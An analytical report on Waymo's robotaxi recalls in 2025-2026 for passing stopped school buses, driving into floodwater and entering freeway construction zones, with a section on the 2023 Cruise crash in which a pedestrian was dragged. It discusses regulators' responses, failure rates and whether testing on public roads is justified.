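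Between autumn 2025 and summer 2026, Waymo recalled its cars three times over how they handled stopped school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. No customer had to bring in a car, because Waymo owns them all and changed their software or area of operation itself.

### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars often stopped but did not stay stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school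 bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove the car on.

As with Uber's car in Tempe, the danger came from how one piece of software used the output of another, though neither seems dangerous by itself.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had spread through the fleet. The car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then continued before the stop arm had gone back in. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus, close to students who were getting off. A media report of that incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week and calls earlier similar incidents very likely.

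Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing why such events had become more frequent. The company decided on 30 October to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and installed it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's cars drove roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known case and the last car's update. Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the fix successfully, but not how.

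By 20 November 2025, cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In a letter that day, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers described one car that drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. They demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Four days later, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service because it believed the fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal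 school bus passing* (2025).

The district's strongest complaint was that five of the 19 passes came after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the updates were in place. Some cars didn't get the fix until 17 November, so those five passes are weaker evidence that it failed than another pass on 1 December, which the district reported to Reuters (in a copy kept by the AI Incident Database).

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo passed a school bus for a different reason. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car first stopped correctly for the bus, which was on the other side of the road. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles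 also passed the bus.

The November fix could not have prevented this, because it changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying stopped. In this case the software had kept the car stationary, and a person answered its query incorrectly. But the query suggests that the software couldn't reliably detect whether the signals were on. If so, Waymo had removed one reason its cars passed buses, but another remained.

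By 23 January, when the NTSB opened its investigation, the Austin district had documented 23 passes, according to Education Week (2026). That was four more than in the November letter, over roughly six weeks of school, excluding holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, about nine would have been expected, and the chance of four or fewer would have been about 5 percent. So the fix probably reduced the number of passes but didn't stop them.

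In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, this time into the recall itself, because it said "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The inquiry covers 2,895 cars and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

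Both statements can be true, and neither gives a failure rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year had passed since. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after, most would have come after it, even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost three quarters. The fleet was also driving about twice as many miles by mid-2026, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

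Police can cite a car for an illegal pass only if someone sees it, so Waymo's reply is weaker evidence than it would be if every pass led to a citation. In that case, by the rule of three, about 20 weeks of school since March without a pass would support a rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of what Austin had recorded. The Verge Today (2026) suggests that most known incidents happened in Austin partly because the city had recently put cameras on all its stop arms, and that similar incidents elsewhere may go unnoticed. Waymo's own recordings would be a better source than citations, and NHTSA can ask for them.

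### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but the car slowed down and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said its cars might slow down for such water on faster roads but not stop.

This time Waymo restricted operation on the same day. It shrank the operational design domain by using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 cars. When Waymo filed it on 6 May, the final remedy was still in development, and NHTSA (2026) told the company to describe the remedy in an amended report.

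The restriction soon failed. In May, two Waymos stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company suspended its service in Dallas, Houston, Austin and three other cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Waymo had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service. A restriction based on weather and maps works only if someone can predict where water will collect. Suspending service in whole cities is cruder, but it doesn't require such a local forecast.

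### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into roadworks in two groups of events, which it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

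The first correction may have been too narrow, because it dealt with closed freeways and ramps, while the Bay Area cars entered construction zones from the next lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. A Bay Area passenger told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that his car had sped up among the construction signs and that the police had chased it.

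As a remedy, Waymo improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave these zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in construction zones and gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo began installing these changes on 16 June, and the cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

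Waymo's cars then went about 19 weeks before the next reported entry. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, in The Straits Times). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, and also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

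Nineteen weeks may sound like a successful field check. Before the remedy, however, Waymo had reported entries on only three dates in about 27 weeks of freeway service, or one every nine weeks. At that rate, the chance of 19 quiet weeks with no improvement at all is

e^(−19/9) ≈ 12 percent

An engineer looking at the record in October would have had some reason for optimism, but not enough to call the problem solved.

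### What the filings disclose about the cause

Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field of NHTSA's recall form blank in all three reports, so outsiders have to infer the cause from other parts of the form.

| Recall | What Waymo disclosed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | New predictions about other road users set off a feature meant to avoid blocking buses | Whether a neural network made the predictions, and why tests before release missed the effect |
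| Flooded roads | The software detected the water and slowed the car without stopping it | Whether it misjudged the depth or lacked a rule for stopping |
| Construction zones | The software gave other hazards too much priority, failed to recognise the zone, or both | Which of these happened on which occasion, and whether missing map data contributed |

Only the school bus report describes a mechanism. Even that report doesn't show that a deep neural network was at fault, because the mistake might lie in the prediction, the feature that used it, or both.

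As with the missed stop sign, the right fix depends on the cause. Training on more pictures of cones won't help if a planning rule gives cones too little weight or the map lacks that night's closure. Waymo's fix for construction zones addressed recognition, priorities and planned closures together. Changing all three was a sensible safety measure, but it makes it harder to tell which one was inadequate in the November failure.

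NHTSA can demand more information than the form contains. On 3 December 2025, it sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which contained detailed questions about the school bus incidents. Waymo had finished installing the fix before it decided to file a recall. With a medical device's change control plan, by contrast, the regulator approves the plan before the manufacturer makes changes under it.

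### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Waymo's three recalls concern cars that failed to stop when they should have or drove where they should not have. A driverless car can also add to the harm after a collision. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped.

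The car's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after such an impact, so it set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet before stopping. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a minor collision because it gets the car out of traffic, but with a person under the car, the safe response was to stay still. Tests that measure how often a car hits someone can miss this kind of failure, since they usually end at the impact.

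Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in such a case. It estimated that without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few companies would encounter such a collision in testing before release. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did by June 2026, would cover that distance in about three weeks to six months.

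The aftermath also showed that incident reporting can fail because regulators depend on the company to hand over all its recordings. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, and said one reason was that the company had not at first disclosed the dragging. In a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

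### Low crash rates and repeated mistakes

Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling when California barred the company from the state's freeways, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The falling rate is consistent with the ban because the rate counts only collisions, and none of the cases Waymo reported of its cars passing buses or entering construction zones led to one.

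A few collisions with children near stopped school buses would barely change the fleet's overall injury crash rate. At 4 million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet has about 140 injury crashes a year. Suppose its cars illegally pass 100 stopped school buses a year and hit a child in 1 of every 1,000 passes. That would add one injury crash every ten years, raising the overall rate by less than 0.1 percent. If a faulty software release made these passes ten times as common, the overall rate would still rise by less than 1 percent.

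A better measure is the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally. It rises as soon as the cars start running a faulty release, and regulators could compare it with the share for human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses, but the filing contains no figures for either people or Waymo's cars.

Shared software also makes mistakes cluster. The 13 construction zone entries in the recall happened on three dates, and the next three cars entered the same closure on one day. A road crew could therefore have to deal with several cars in one shift.

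The same property makes repairs fast. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, and no campaign could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But the school bus fault had also arrived in an update, so a fleet needs checking after every release, not only the first.

### Learning from public roads

These recalls have intensified a dispute over whether companies may use public roads to find hazards they didn't know about. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon accuses Waymo of gambling with children's lives. "They say they like the odds, but it is not their gamble to make," he wrote in his newsletter, as quoted by The Verge Today. Waymo's Vishay Nihalani, who manages its operations products, told ABC News that people shouldn't expect perfection and that the important thing is to learn from the situations the cars encounter (Good Morning America).

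The argument for keeping driverless cars on the road is that grounding them would also lead to injuries. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the car had slowed from 17 mph to under 6, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026)). That is the company's own estimate, and NHTSA is still investigating the crash. Waymo's published record also suggests that its cars are safer, since human drivers in its benchmark have about 0.2 more crashes with serious injury or death per million miles than its cars do. If that difference is real and human drivers would make the same trips instead, grounding a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would lead to about 0.8 more such crashes a week.

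Most disputes concern smaller restrictions, where the harm prevented and the harm caused are much closer. One example is the Austin district's demand that Waymo stop driving during certain hours. If a tenth of Waymo's 2 million weekly miles were in Austin at the time, and a quarter of those fell in the hours the district named, stopping would have shifted 50,000 miles a week to human drivers and led to about 0.01 more serious crashes a week. The cars were passing about 1.5 buses a week, so stopping would have prevented more harm than it caused if more than 1 in 150 passes led to a serious injury. Nineteen passes without a collision are too few to show whether the rate was that high, since by the rule of three it could have been as high as 1 in 6.

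It may well be below 1 in 150, in which case Waymo's refusal was defensible on the numbers. But the calculation assumes that Waymo's national advantage holds in Austin, where the insurers' institute did not find one. It also gives all injuries equal weight. Koopman objects that a company should not make this trade on behalf of children who get no say in it, and a better estimate of the odds doesn't answer that objection. The usual reply is that human drivers also endanger these children without their consent.

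The argument from learning is weaker in these cases than it first appears, because school buses, floods and roadworks are known hazards. Anyone drawing up a list of tests for an American city would include all three, and a company can stage a stopped bus or a row of cones on a private track. Companies can discover some combinations of circumstances only by driving on public roads, and the rule about blocking buses may be an example. But the argument also assumes that the cars stop making a mistake once the company has learned of it, and in all three cases similar incidents followed the first countermeasure.

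A company can also keep learning from public roads without running its cars driverless. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. These cars still encounter real roadworks, and the specialist can brake before the car reaches the crew. Testing this way is slower and more expensive, and the person behind the wheel may not be watching, as happened in Tempe. It is still a better way to check a fix for a known hazard than sending the cars back out with nobody inside who can stop them.
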